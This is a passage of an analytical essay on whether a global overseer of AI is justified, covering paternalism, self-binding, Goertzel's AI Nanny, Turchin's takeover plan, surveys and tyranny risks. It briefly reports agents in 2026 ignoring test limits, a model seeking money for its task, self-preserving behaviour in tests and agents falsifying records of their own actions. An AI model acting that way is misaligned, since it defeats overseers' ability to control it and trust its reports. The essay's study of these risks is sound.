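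Concentration also lets either of the two wreck a wider deal. According to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) brokered a 15 per cent minimum tax on companies in 2021, but the effort unravelled when Trump withdrew the United States.

AI meets more or fewer of the conditions depending on what the overseer is asked to control. A rule that developers must disconnect dangerous tests from the internet burdens developers little, can be checked by inspectors looking for a cable, and doesn't reduce either country's lead. A worldwide cap on AI ability fails most of the conditions, much as the Baruch Plan did. Governments can change some of this by penalizing countries that stay out. For instance, they could sell advanced chips only to countries that accept inspection, much as the ozone treaty's members refused to trade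 with outsiders. That would work on most countries while the chips come from a few suppliers, but it would work less well on China as China learns to make more of its own.

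## Whether protecting people from themselves is paternalism

Someone could accept that a global overseer would work and still object that adults don't need a guardian. The phrase "protecting us from ourselves" invites that objection because it sounds like what a parent does for a child. Paternalism means restricting a person's freedom for that person's own good. Whether global oversight is paternalistic depends on who "us" and "ourselves" are, and the phrase has at least four meanings.

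| Meaning | Example | Who faces the restriction | Who gets the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a person from their own choice | A ban on taking an untested drug that an AI system designed | The person who wants the drug | The same person |
| Protecting some people from others | Limits on who can order the DNA of a dangerous virus | Would-be attackers, along with honest buyers | Possible victims |
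| Protecting everyone from a result nobody wanted | An enforced safety rule for rival AI developers | All the rivals | The rivals and everyone else |
| Protecting future people from those now alive | A ban on work that might cause extinction | People now alive | People not yet born |

The classic test is the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use force on an adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Friends may reason and plead with someone who is ruining himself, but not compel him.

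By this test, only the drug ban is paternalism. Limits on virus DNA inconvenience honest buyers to protect possible victims.

The rule for rival developers is less obvious, because the rivals are among the people it protects. Mill discussed a similar case in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). Suppose factory workers would all be better off with a nine-hour day, but each could earn more by working ten hours while the others worked nine. A voluntary agreement would not last. Mill thought a law limiting hours would carry out the workers' own judgement of their interests instead of overruling it. The teams in the race model are in the same position, since each would accept full precautions if it could be sure the others would take them too.

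A rule for the sake of future people is not paternalism either, but it fits the harm principle badly, because if everyone dies there will be no future people to harm. A supporter who relies on future people must also claim that it would be bad if they never lived, which philosophers dispute. Most supporters can avoid this dispute, because extinction would also kill everyone now alive.

When supporters of global oversight speak of protecting people from themselves, they nearly always mean protecting some people from others, or everyone from a result nobody wanted. Bostrom's "easy nukes" are an example of the first, and his over-sensitive climate and Amodei's race between companies are examples of the second. None of the seven functions in the recent proposals, from incident reports to the response to a breach, would restrain anyone purely for that person's own good. The charge of paternalism,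 in the strict sense, therefore fails.

Honest mistakes come closest to being an exception. Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, an official may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the official should warn him and let him decide. AI developers have been warned, and some of them judge the risk acceptable, so Mill would let them proceed if they were endangering only themselves.

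### Limits on restraint for other people's sake

A rule can be bad even if it isn't paternalistic. Nearly everything people do puts someone else at some risk, so the harm principle could justify almost any control if the size of the risk were ignored.

Mill faced this problem with poisons, which murderers use but most customers buy for innocent reasons. He accepted warning labels and a register of each buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. He rejected a general licence, in the form of a doctor's certificate for every buyer, because it would make poisons expensive for everyone and sometimes impossible to get. But his poisons killed a few people at a time, and the case for a licence is much stronger if one buyer could kill millions.

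Restraint can also cost lives. Suppose that AI would soon produce medicines that save a million people a year, and that an overseer delays them by one year. (The figure is invented.) With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs, on average, if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by more than

1,000,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.012 per cent,

or about 1 in 8,200. People who put the risk of extinction at several per cent will think that a useful year of safety work easily passes this test. People who consider the risk negligible will think the patients die for nothing. Calling the delay paternalistic misdescribes the patients' complaint, which is that they would pay for other people's safety without having agreed to.

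### Ulysses and his crew

Supporters can defend such oversight as self-binding, which means accepting a constraint now to prevent a choice one expects to regret later. This defence would answer even a complaint about consent. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go. The ropes stop him from doing what he wants during the song, but they carry out what he decided beforehand. If humanity could restrain itself in this way, protection from ourselves would be a use of freedom.

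The philosopher Jon Elster analysed such cases in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), and the economist Thomas Schelling collected modern ones. In one, patients addicted to cocaine at a Denver clinic wrote letters confessing to their drug use. The clinic would mail a patient's letter if they failed a drug test.

A simple model shows why a government might want such a device. Suppose the government counts everything in the future at half its value, and releasing an AI system will bring an immediate gain of 10 and cause harm of 15 a year later. Months before the release, both lie in the future, so the government weighs a gain of 5 against a harm of 7.5 and decides not to go ahead. On the release day, the gain counts in full, so the government weighs 10 against 7.5 and decides to release the system. If it can foresee this change, it has a reason to sign a treaty that removes the option.

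Some commitments are meant to change what others do, rather than to guard against one's own weakness. Schelling discussed such commitments in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). An army, for example, may burn the bridge behind it to convince the enemy that it won't retreat. Most proposed AI agreements are closer to this kind of commitment, because each state would accept limits mainly to get its rivals to accept them. They are ordinary bargains, and the case for them doesn't depend on humanity having a weak will.

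The defence's weak point is that humanity isn't one person. Ulysses chose the ropes, and they held only him. A government that signs a treaty also binds citizens who voted against it and people not yet born. The coalition Scher and colleagues propose would also pressure states with no seat on its council. Elster came to share this worry. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he gave up much of his earlier comparison between constitutions and self-binding, and quoted the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others.

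A right to leave would help preserve consent, but it would also make the oversight less binding. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw with three months' notice, and North Korea used that clause. A treaty without an exit would bind states more firmly, but it would also hold later generations to a promise they never made. Mill argued on similar grounds that people should not be allowed to sell themselves into slavery. He reasoned that a person's choices deserve respect because the person is free, and this choice would end that freedom.

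The story also depends on a crew who can't hear the song, but an overseer's staff would have the same ambitions and fears as everybody else. Two proposals try to solve this problem, one by improving people and the other by putting a machine in charge of them.

### Unfit for the future

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human moral psychology lags behind human power. People's moral dispositions evolved in small groups with simple tools, when hardly anyone could affect a stranger far away. Persson and Savulescu describe several tendencies that suited that life:

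- People care much more about the near future than about the distant future.
- They sympathise with family and neighbours far more than with strangers, and their sympathy doesn't grow with the number of victims.
- They feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent, and hardly responsible at all for harm they cause together with millions of others.

People with these dispositions can now kill at a distance and change the climate. Persson and Savulescu add that it is generally easier to do harm than good. A driver can kill several pedestrians in a few seconds, but rarely gets the chance to save as many. As people gain power, the harm one person can do therefore tends to grow faster than the good.

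Persson and Savulescu worry most about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and about environmental damage such as climate change. They doubt that liberal democracies can deal with either, since voters rarely choose politicians who ask them to make sacrifices for strangers and descendants. They accept more surveillance than most liberals do. They also call for research into moral enhancement, which would include traditional moral education and, if scientists ever find safe and effective methods, drugs or genetic changes. In a 2008 paper, they argued that a safe enhancement should probably be compulsory, because the people who most need it are the least likely to volunteer.

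In their view, the danger lies in ordinary human character, so "protecting us from ourselves" is almost literal. Hawking similarly said in his 2017 interview that evolution had built aggression into human genes, though his remedy was logic and reason.

Compulsory moral treatment would not be paternalism in Mill's sense, because its purpose is to protect other people. It is still much harder to accept than most paternalism. A seat-belt law is paternalistic but places almost no burden on the driver, whereas moral treatment would involve doctors changing the characters of people who had harmed nobody.

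The philosopher John Harris objected in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that people need the freedom to do wrong, since there is little virtue in doing what one can't avoid. Persson and Savulescu answered with a thought experiment about the "God Machine", a computer that reads everyone's intentions and changes them only when somebody is about to do something terrible, such as commit murder. People who would never form such an intention live as before. They conclude that most people would lose little freedom, and that the lives saved outweigh the freedom the rest would lose. They are right that the freedom to murder has little value, but their conclusion depends on the machine's builders having drawn up the right list of forbidden intentions and on nobody ever lengthening it.

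In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that evolved psychology limits morality less than many people suppose. Movements against slavery, for example, extended concern to strangers within a few generations, too quickly for genetic change to explain. The ozone treaty also supports their view, since the people who negotiated it had the same evolved psychology as everyone else. Persson and Savulescu could reply that the treaty required little sacrifice once manufacturers had substitutes, and that stopping climate change requires more.

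Moral enhancement would also work better against some dangers than others. It would do little to stop the rare person who wants to destroy civilisation, because that person would avoid the treatment. Bostrom expects only a modest benefit even from halving the number of such people. Moral enhancement might help more with rivalry, since halving the teams' enmity in the race model lowers the risk of disaster, although a large risk remains in most cases.

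No suitable treatment exists. The hormone oxytocin once looked promising because it can increase trust, but experiments by the psychologist Carsten De Dreu and colleagues suggested that it can also increase favouritism towards one's own group. Persson and Savulescu also admit that people who have not had the treatment would have to develop it and use it wisely. People who want the treatment because they distrust human nature therefore have reason to distrust those who would provide it.

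### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposes an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad, humanlike abilities, to "protect us from ourselves and our technology". The AGI would delay the "Singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence, until people had worked out how to make it go well.

The AI Nanny would have these components:

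- Intelligence "somewhat above the human level", which Goertzel compares to the distance between humans and apes.
- Links to powerful surveillance systems all over the world, both online and in physical space.
- Control of a huge number of robots, with connections to factories, buildings and self-driving cars.
- Goals that its designers write in explicitly, and a strong inhibition against changing them or rapidly increasing its own intelligence.
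- Instructions to prevent any technology that threatens its work, and to help end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods.
- A strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.
- Instructions to stay open to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its goals, and to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

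Goertzel gives five reasons for building an AI nanny. Nobody can stop technology from advancing. As it advances, small groups can do more damage with less skill and money, and people become less able to monitor what others are building. A nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably start a good Singularity. Finally, a permanent limit on new technology would be undesirable. He regards the last reason as a value judgement and the others as factual claims that are likely but uncertain. Hanson could find no data to support the claim about small groups.

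Goertzel has no affection for the plan. He calls it odious, and says that government is odious too but apparently necessary.

The AI Nanny's police work is mostly not paternalistic, because it would stop people from endangering others. But Goertzel also wants it to look after people's health and material needs, which is much closer to paternalism. The test of majority opposition is a weak safeguard for consent, since a minority could object to everything without effect. The test also doesn't require a vote. The machine itself would estimate what people would oppose if they knew about it, so it would be acting on a prediction, whereas Ulysses's crew had his actual order.

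Anyone who agreed to the plan would probably die before it ended. Goertzel calls the figure of 200 years somewhat arbitrary, and suggests that people could restart the AI Nanny for another couple of centuries if the hard problems remained unsolved. His journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers an AI Nanny that holds off the Singularity forever. A permanent AI Nanny would not fit his own sense of the word, which he chose because a nanny leaves once the children have grown up.

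### The problem the AI Nanny was meant to postpone

The most damaging objection is to Goertzel's claim that an AI Nanny would be the easier machine to build. *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested a safe one would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a "Friendly" AI, one that reliably serves human values. If so, people would have to solve most of those problems before they could use a Nanny to gain time to work on them.

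Goertzel has a partial answer. He thinks the hardest problem is making an AI keep its goals while it repeatedly redesigns itself, and the AI Nanny would not redesign itself this way. That would make the task easier, but other hard problems would remain. The machine would have to predict correctly what most people would oppose, accept correction from people it could easily outwit, and give up control of the world on schedule. Goertzel concedes that nobody could specify its goals precisely, and he wants people to get a feel for how it behaves before they give it much power. He replies only "Oops" to the worry that somebody might discover a fatal flaw after the launch.

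He also assumed an AI whose designers write its goals in explicitly. He admitted that the task might be harder with a machine whose inner workings its designers understood poorly, such as a close copy of a human brain. Today's frontier models are closer to that harder case, because developers shape their behaviour through training and can't write a goal in directly. In the summer of 2026, agents far less powerful than the AI Nanny ignored the limits of their tests.

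Goertzel is least convincing when he explains why the AI Nanny would not seek ever more power. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any AI with goals would try to acquire resources. Goertzel replies that this applies only to an AI that competes with others of similar strength, and that the AI Nanny would have no such rivals. But Claude Mythos 5 tried to get money to complete its task, with no rival involved.

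People might also corrupt the project before it began. One critic asked Goertzel whether the builders would secretly program the machine to obey only them. Goertzel answered that rivals who suspected this would probably capture the builders and torture them for the password, so the builders have a good reason not to do it. He also suggests an open, international and democratic project. That would be a better safeguard, but it would need much of the cooperation that was missing when the AI Nanny seemed necessary.

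The researcher Alexey Turchin tries to avoid the control problem with a less intelligent machine. Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* describes an "AI Police" built from narrow AI, meaning systems that are good at particular tasks such as searching records or recognising faces. The plan has four steps:

1. A nuclear superpower, probably through a secret intelligence agency, uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over other states.
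2. It uses that advantage to take control of the world.
3. It sets up worldwide surveillance to detect dangerous work on AI, biology and nuclear weapons.
4. It bans research on advanced AI, or lets it continue slowly along some safe path.

Turchin says he does not recommend this plan. He presents it as the most logical course for a hypothetical rational agent, and calls it potentially dangerous and immoral. The advantage might last no more than a year, and a state that overestimated its lead could start a world war. A successful takeover might produce a totalitarian or corrupt world government. He would much prefer a peaceful UN committee for preventing global risks, although he thinks it would also need an AI Police.

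The narrow version avoids putting a superhuman machine in charge by giving worldwide power to a few people, although people are supposedly what everyone needs protection from. Turchin also sees that the control problem could return. The new government might fail to foresee new dangers without advanced AI, but if it used advanced AI, it would have to control that AI. His plan is also out of date. He wrote that narrow AI was advancing while AGI lagged behind, but the strongest systems are now general-purpose models, so an agency building an AI Police today would probably want to use those.

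### Misuse and machine action in one argument

Advocates today usually ask for something milder, and openly combine the two kinds of protection. One example is Jerome Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project, a futures research network, and chairs a panel on AGI for the UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly. Glenn (2026) writes that technological risks used to come mainly from people's misuse, but now also come from the actions of AGI itself.

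Glenn's history leaves out accidental harms, such as the damage to the ozone layer from chemicals in refrigerators that nobody was misusing. But his distinction is useful for particular dangers. States or terrorists could use AGI to build weapons or attack power grids, and a few companies or countries could use it to dominate everyone else. AGI might also develop objectives of its own and seek the power to carry them out. Glenn says that current frontier models already show self-preserving behaviour. Researchers have seen such behaviour in artificial tests, but no agent resisted a shutdown in the incidents of 2026.

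Glenn compares people to parents of AI, whereas Goertzel compares them to children whom the machine looks after. In Glenn's comparison, today's narrow AI is like young children, AGI is like teenagers, and superintelligence is like adults whom nobody controls any longer. He concludes that regulation has to come early, while the parents still have influence. The comparison is charming but unreliable, since children are much like their parents and have human feelings that the parents did not have to design.

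He wants the UN General Assembly to consider four measures, and they deal with the two kinds of danger to different degrees.

| Glenn's proposal | Against misuse by people | Against actions by the machine |
|---|---|---|
| An observatory that tracks progress and gives early warnings | Shows who is close to a dangerous ability | Shows when systems are becoming harder to control |
| International certification | Checks security, which makes theft harder | Checks for deception and loss of control |
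| A UN framework convention with tiers of risk and "red lines" | Can restrict who does high-risk work | Can stop work on systems that nobody can control |
| A study of whether to create a UN agency | Depends on the powers the agency gets | Depends on the powers the agency gets |

Combining the two arguments helps because a government that doubts one danger may still act on the other. But it can also hide a conflict between the remedies. The safest way to prevent misuse may be to let only a few trusted organisations have the strongest models, but that would increase the concentration of power that Glenn also fears.

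### What the public supports

If most people wanted these restraints, including for themselves, global oversight would look more like self-binding. The best recent evidence is an experiment from December 2025. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They showed each person nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and asked which proposal in each pair the person preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

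People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. They also preferred international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules. Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules, so support for international rules is weakest in the two countries whose participation matters most.

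The average preference for international rules also looks fragile. It was nearly 3 points stronger in whichever of the three subject areas people saw last than in the one they saw first, a difference almost as large as the average preference itself. Opinions that change this much within one questionnaire might change more in a political campaign.

American support looks much higher when the question is about a particular treaty. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August that year. After reading arguments on both sides, 74 per cent favoured the United States "actively working with other nations to create an international treaty" against lethal autonomous weapons, which fire without a human decision. The proposed treaty would have a UN agency inspect members' weapons systems. Support was similar among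 Republicans (75 per cent) and Democrats (77 per cent). The sample came from panels of people who had signed up to take surveys, so it may differ from the public in ways that weighting doesn't correct.

The two results are compatible. Lundgren and Tallberg made people choose between national and international rules, while Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked about a treaty without offering a national law as an alternative. Many Americans may like a treaty without preferring it to an American law. Of those asked about the treaty, 60 per cent also found it convincing that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties and that countries outside the treaty would gain an advantage.

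Neither survey shows which danger people want protection from. The phrase "AI harms" covers misuse, accidents and loss of control. The Program for Public Consultation described "bad actors" and uncontrollable AI separately in its introduction, but didn't ask whether either was a reason to support the treaty. In one of its arguments for the ban, it combined the two, warning that the weapons might malfunction or that an enemy might hack them. A brief search found no survey from 2025 or 2026 that separates these reasons.

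Such an experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could describe the same treaty to three random groups and give each group a different reason for it: attacks by people, honest mistakes, or machines that act on their own. If about 70 per cent of people supported the treaty, the researchers would need roughly 1,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between any two groups.

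## Whether the overseer could be worse than the danger

Even an overseer that most people wanted could turn against them. To prevent a catastrophe, it would have to be able to find and stop any dangerous project in the world. Whoever controlled that power could also use it to find and stop political opponents, and no outside state would be strong enough to intervene. This is an objection to premise 6, that the benefits of an overseer would exceed its dangers. Hawking raised it right after mentioning world government.

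### Tyranny without a rival

The economist Bryan Caplan developed the objection in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Totalitarian governments demand complete obedience and try to control every part of life. According to the overview *Stable totalitarianism*, they killed more than 100 million people in less than a century.

Caplan asked why such governments had not lasted. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises his answer. Foreign armies defeated some, and others softened after a dictator died, as the Soviet Union did under Nikita Khrushchev, partly because the new leaders knew that people in freer countries lived better. In a 2005 post on the economics site Econlib, Caplan described this as a dilemma. A totalitarian state survives only if each generation of leaders believes in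 it, but while free countries exist, it has to expose its future leaders to them or fall dangerously behind.

A world government would remove the dilemma, because no free country would be left to envy or keep up with. Better surveillance, reliable lie detectors, or drugs that kept a dictator alive for centuries would also help such a regime last.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He quoted the figure in a later post on Econlib (2008), along with his warning that exaggerated fears of doomsday might become the excuse for world government. He admitted that the number involved guesswork and that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower, partly because it is estimating the chance of a regime that never ends, while Caplan's definition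 would include one that collapsed after 1,500 years.

The 5 per cent also covers futures in which nobody builds an overseer, so it doesn't show how much an overseer would add to the risk, which is the number premise 6 depends on.

Caplan's mechanism works fully only if free states disappear, and an inspectorate set up by treaty would leave its members with their own armies, elections and borders. But a rule that applies everywhere has a milder version of the same fault. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet". Likewise, if a global authority unfairly refused a researcher a licence, the researcher could not move to a country with a different rule.

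In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the sociologist James Hughes argues that people notice the harm governments do more readily than the harm caused by too little government. He claims that even Stalin's worst excesses affected the average person less than the absence of government in Somalia. That is doubtful, given that famine killed millions under Stalin. The comparison also tells us little about global oversight, because people without a world government still have national ones. But Hughes is right that any judgment about a global overseer should also consider the dangers of not having one.

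### Capture and shared mistakes

Even without becoming a tyranny, an overseer could do great harm if leading states or companies captured it for their own purposes. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay replying to Bostrom, argues that this is how governments normally behave. Most subsidise fossil fuels and farming despite the environmental damage, though they have the power to stop. A government's ability to solve a problem is therefore a weak reason to expect that it will.

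The essay adds that capture gets easier as the population grows. Suppose a company wants a favour worth $1 billion. In a country of 10 million people, the favour costs each person $100, and some of them will object. In a world of 8.2 billion people, it costs each person 12 cents, and hardly anyone will notice.

This argument applies best to an overseer that can grant something valuable. Lobbyists have little to gain from a body that only keeps a register of accidents, but a licence to train frontier AI could be worth billions, especially if the authority refused one to every newcomer.

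An honest overseer can still be wrong, and its mistake would apply everywhere. Suppose ten regulators each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly banning a useful medicine. The chance that all ten ban it is one in ten billion, so patients somewhere will almost certainly get it, and regulators that banned it can learn from the results. With a single world regulator, there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody gets it.

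The unilateralist's curse makes having ten regulators a disadvantage when a technology could destroy civilisation, because the most permissive regulator would decide for everyone. Central control is therefore safer for such technologies, but it is worse when one permissive country could show the others that they were too cautious.

Real regulators are less independent than this. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson observes that officials and experts already form a worldwide community whose members are reluctant to stray far from one another's policies on pandemics, nuclear power, aviation and much else. If he is right, part of the danger exists without a world government, and a formal overseer would add less to it than the example suggests.

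In that essay, Hanson worries mainly that a world government would decay. Large software systems and legal codes become tangled and hard to change, older companies grow more slowly, and empires fall. Competitors usually replace a company or an empire that decays, but a world government would have no competitors to replace it. He presents this as a question for research, not a prediction. His worry is in some tension with Caplan's fear, since a government that decays may not last a thousand years.

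In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson writes that existing forms of government are too incompetent to manage the whole world for long. He worries more about a competent world government with bad goals. This is a problem for supporters of global oversight, because an overseer has to be competent to catch a secret weapons programme, and the same competence would help it keep power.

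### Delay and secrecy

An overseer could delay technologies that might have protected people. *Enlightenment Values* describes dangerous inventions as having antidotes, as viruses have vaccines, and argues that societies should invent many things at once so that the antidote is less likely to arrive after the danger. Suppose ten inventions arrive in random order, and one is dangerous and another is its antidote. If they arrive one at a time, the antidote comes before the dangerous invention half the time. If they arrive in two batches of five, it comes in an earlier batch or the same one 72 per cent of the time.

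The weakness of this argument is that an invention protects nobody until people have made and distributed it. An attacker may need to release a virus only once, whereas a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Disaster is therefore still possible even if the virus and the vaccine are invented on the same day.

The essay's point about who obeys the rules is stronger. Lasers can enrich uranium more cheaply, for power stations or for bombs. If an international body banned the method, companies such as GE and Hitachi would stop using it, while North Korea might not. The ban would hold back the peaceful use more than the military one. Inspection and penalties can reduce this effect, but a ban without them may be worse than no ban.

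An overseer would also have to keep secrets. Like the government in Bostrom's story of easily made nuclear bombs, it could not always explain a ban without revealing how to build the dangerous technology. Its staff could use the same secrecy to hide an error, a grudge or a favour to a company, and the people affected would have no evidence to challenge.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes an overseer with the power to prevent almost anything, which he calls the "High-tech Panopticon" after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. It is meant for a world in which almost anyone can easily cause mass destruction.

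Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The system works in four stages:

1. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing.
2. If the AI detects something suspicious, it sends the recording to a monitoring station.
3. An official there watches and listens, and may question the wearer or send an inspector, a drone or the police.
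4. The police may arrest a wearer who ignores repeated warnings.

People may remove the tag only where other sensors can watch them, as they can in most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until investigators need to see them. Other people and AI systems watch the officials.

Bostrom writes that monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. For today's 8.2 billion people, that comes to about $1.15 trillion a year. He thinks the system might even save money, because it would prevent so much ordinary crime.

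Bostrom also mentions harsher measures that states might try if they couldn't monitor everyone, such as imprisoning anybody who, on unreliable evidence, seemed to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. If each prisoner's chance were exactly 1 per cent, states would imprison 99 innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, the world has 8,200 of them, and catching them all at that rate would mean imprisoning about 800,000 innocent people. He expects such a policy would be popular after attackers had destroyed a few great cities.

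Bostrom writes that his paper offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against stronger surveillance and global governance. He concludes that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives people one reason to want these powers. That reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true, and other reasons may outweigh it. He chose the Orwellian name "freedom tag" to remind readers how rulers could misuse the device. Many readers nevertheless believe that he recommends the panopticon. *Enlightenment Values* repeatedly calls it his plan, although it also acknowledges that he doesn't claim it would be desirable overall.

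He has serious reservations. Despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, an intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone, and people who felt watched might become bland and guarded. A world government would be a "single point of failure", because a bad ideology that captured it might never allow the experiments that could prove the ideology wrong. Even a system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for use by anyone who gained control of it. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories, better tracking of biological equipment and protection for whistleblowers.

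The misreading has some basis. Bostrom does claim that general protection against easy mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. In some cases, he argues, states would have to build the system before the dangerous invention appeared, because building it would take many years and there might be only days of warning. He also says that if a single attack could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the necessary controls. He is describing what safety would require in such a world, without arguing that people should accept it.

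Bostrom devotes almost no space to the disadvantages of stronger government because he considers them already well known. Hanson objects to this on Overcoming Bias. He is happy for Bostrom to look for benefits that others have missed, but thinks people should look equally hard for new dangers.

### Whether the panopticon would reduce the danger

*Enlightenment Values* sets aside concerns about privacy and freedom and argues that a global surveillance state would fail even at preventing catastrophe. Such a state would first have to stay in power, so it would crush opponents and find scapegoats. It would suppress inventions that might create rich and independent rivals, including inventions that could protect people. It would also develop dangerous technologies for its own use. Bostrom himself suggests that a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal to deter anyone from secretly building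 one.

The system would also depend on AI that watched everyone and could alert armed police. In incidents in 2026, OpenAI's agents falsified some records of their own actions, which is a good reason to hesitate before giving AI this role. A fault in the surveillance AI could cause the loss of control that the overseer was supposed to prevent.

Bostrom concedes in his notes that leaders with great powers of surveillance might make foolish decisions that make an accidental catastrophe more likely. He also considers rulers who kill much of their own population to keep power or gain resources. Today that would usually cause revolts and wreck the economy, but AI police could suppress the revolts and robots could replace the workers. But he thinks rulers with such technology would often have less reason to kill, because they would be secure and rich.

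The essay claims more than it proves, because it shows that a surveillance state might behave this way but does not estimate how likely that is or how much other danger the state would remove. Its argument also concerns an extreme case. The essay accepts that moderate international policing could restrain the most dangerous technologies, and cites the control of nuclear weapons as an example. Bostrom and his critics could therefore agree on the first practical measures. They disagree about whether to go further, because Bostrom warns that partial measures protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

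### Safeguards in an emergency

Supporters reply by proposing limits on the overseer. A limit that works in normal times may fail in a crisis, when officials are frightened and the public wants action, so each limit needs testing against the emergency it is designed for.

The simplest limit on an overseer is a narrow scope. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and to settle disputes between states that could devastate civilisation. It doesn't justify letting an overseer police drugs, copyright or opinions. But even in ordinary times, officials will be tempted to widen the scope for popular causes. Bostrom expects surveillance to grow partly because it can prevent child abuse and small terrorist attacks. In an emergency, a danger from an unexpected source would give officials an honest reason to widen the scope further.

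Inspecting large facilities instead of people is a stronger limit because it is physical. An agency that has inspectors in data centres but no cameras in homes can't start watching dissidents overnight, even if its leaders want to. Bostrom says a panopticon would take years to build, and from this point of view the delay is a protection. The limit should hold in an AI emergency as long as dangerous systems need thousands of chips. But inspecting large facilities would be useless if someone could make a deadly virus in a kitchen, and it becomes less effective as better algorithms let smaller machines do the same work.

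Dividing the overseer's powers makes it harder for one group to take control. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before a surveillance system operates, and officials see only the information they need. If there were five such parties, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that all five were corrupt would be about 0.03 per cent. But if each also had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing in a real emergency, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23 per cent.

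| Consent needed from | Chance that corrupt parties can switch it on alone | Chance that wrong refusals block it in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.03% | 23% |
| Any three | 6% | 0.1% |

Both rules look better than giving one party sole control, which would carry a 20 per cent chance of abuse. But the figures hold only if the five parties judge independently. If the same alarming report frightens them all, or the same government threatens them, requiring five signatures may give little more protection than requiring one.

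Expiry dates have a mixed record. Roman dictators traditionally served for no more than six months, until Sulla and Julius Caesar took the office without that limit. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years, but an all-Nazi parliament renewed it. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French parliament extended a state of emergency six times. It ended after almost two years, but a new law made versions of several emergency powers permanent.

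An expiry date protects people only if somebody independent can refuse to renew the powers. The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that each renewal should need a larger majority, eventually 80 per cent, so that a minority could end an emergency. That suits a response to one incident, such as the shutdown of a particular model, but works badly against a permanent danger. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass and a battery, they could still do so after the powers expired.

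Rights of appeal tend to come late. In October 2001 the United Nations put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on a list of suspected supporters of Al-Qaeda, and governments froze his assets. He could not see the evidence or appeal to an independent body at the UN. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that the EU had violated his rights, and in 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases. The UN removed him from the list in 2012.

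An overseer could let officials act first and hold a hearing within days, with judges who can see secret evidence and order compensation. This would work tolerably well for a company whose training run officials had wrongly stopped, because money can repair most of the loss, but it would work badly for someone wrongly imprisoned.

Representation for small states, which Mottley demanded at Bridgetown, might prevent the largest powers from running the overseer for themselves. It would also give votes to authoritarian governments. In an emergency that unfolds over hours, a few powerful members will probably decide before the others have met. Small states would have more influence over decisions that can wait, such as appointing the judges, approving the budget and voting on whether emergency powers continue. That last vote would also provide the independent check that an expiry date needs, provided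 that the great powers couldn't bribe or threaten enough voters.

### Weighing the two dangers

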